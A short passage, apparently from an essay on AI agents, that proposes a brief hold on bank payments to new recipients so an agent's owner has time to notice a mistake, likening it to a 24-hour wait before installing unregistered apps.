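A short hold on payments to new recipients would partly remedy the problem of speed by giving an agent's owner time to notice a mistake. It would be similar to the 24-hour wait that Google added before people can install an unregistered app. The hold would cause little inconvenience to someone whose agent works in the background, and a bank could impose it whether or not the agent's maker agreed.
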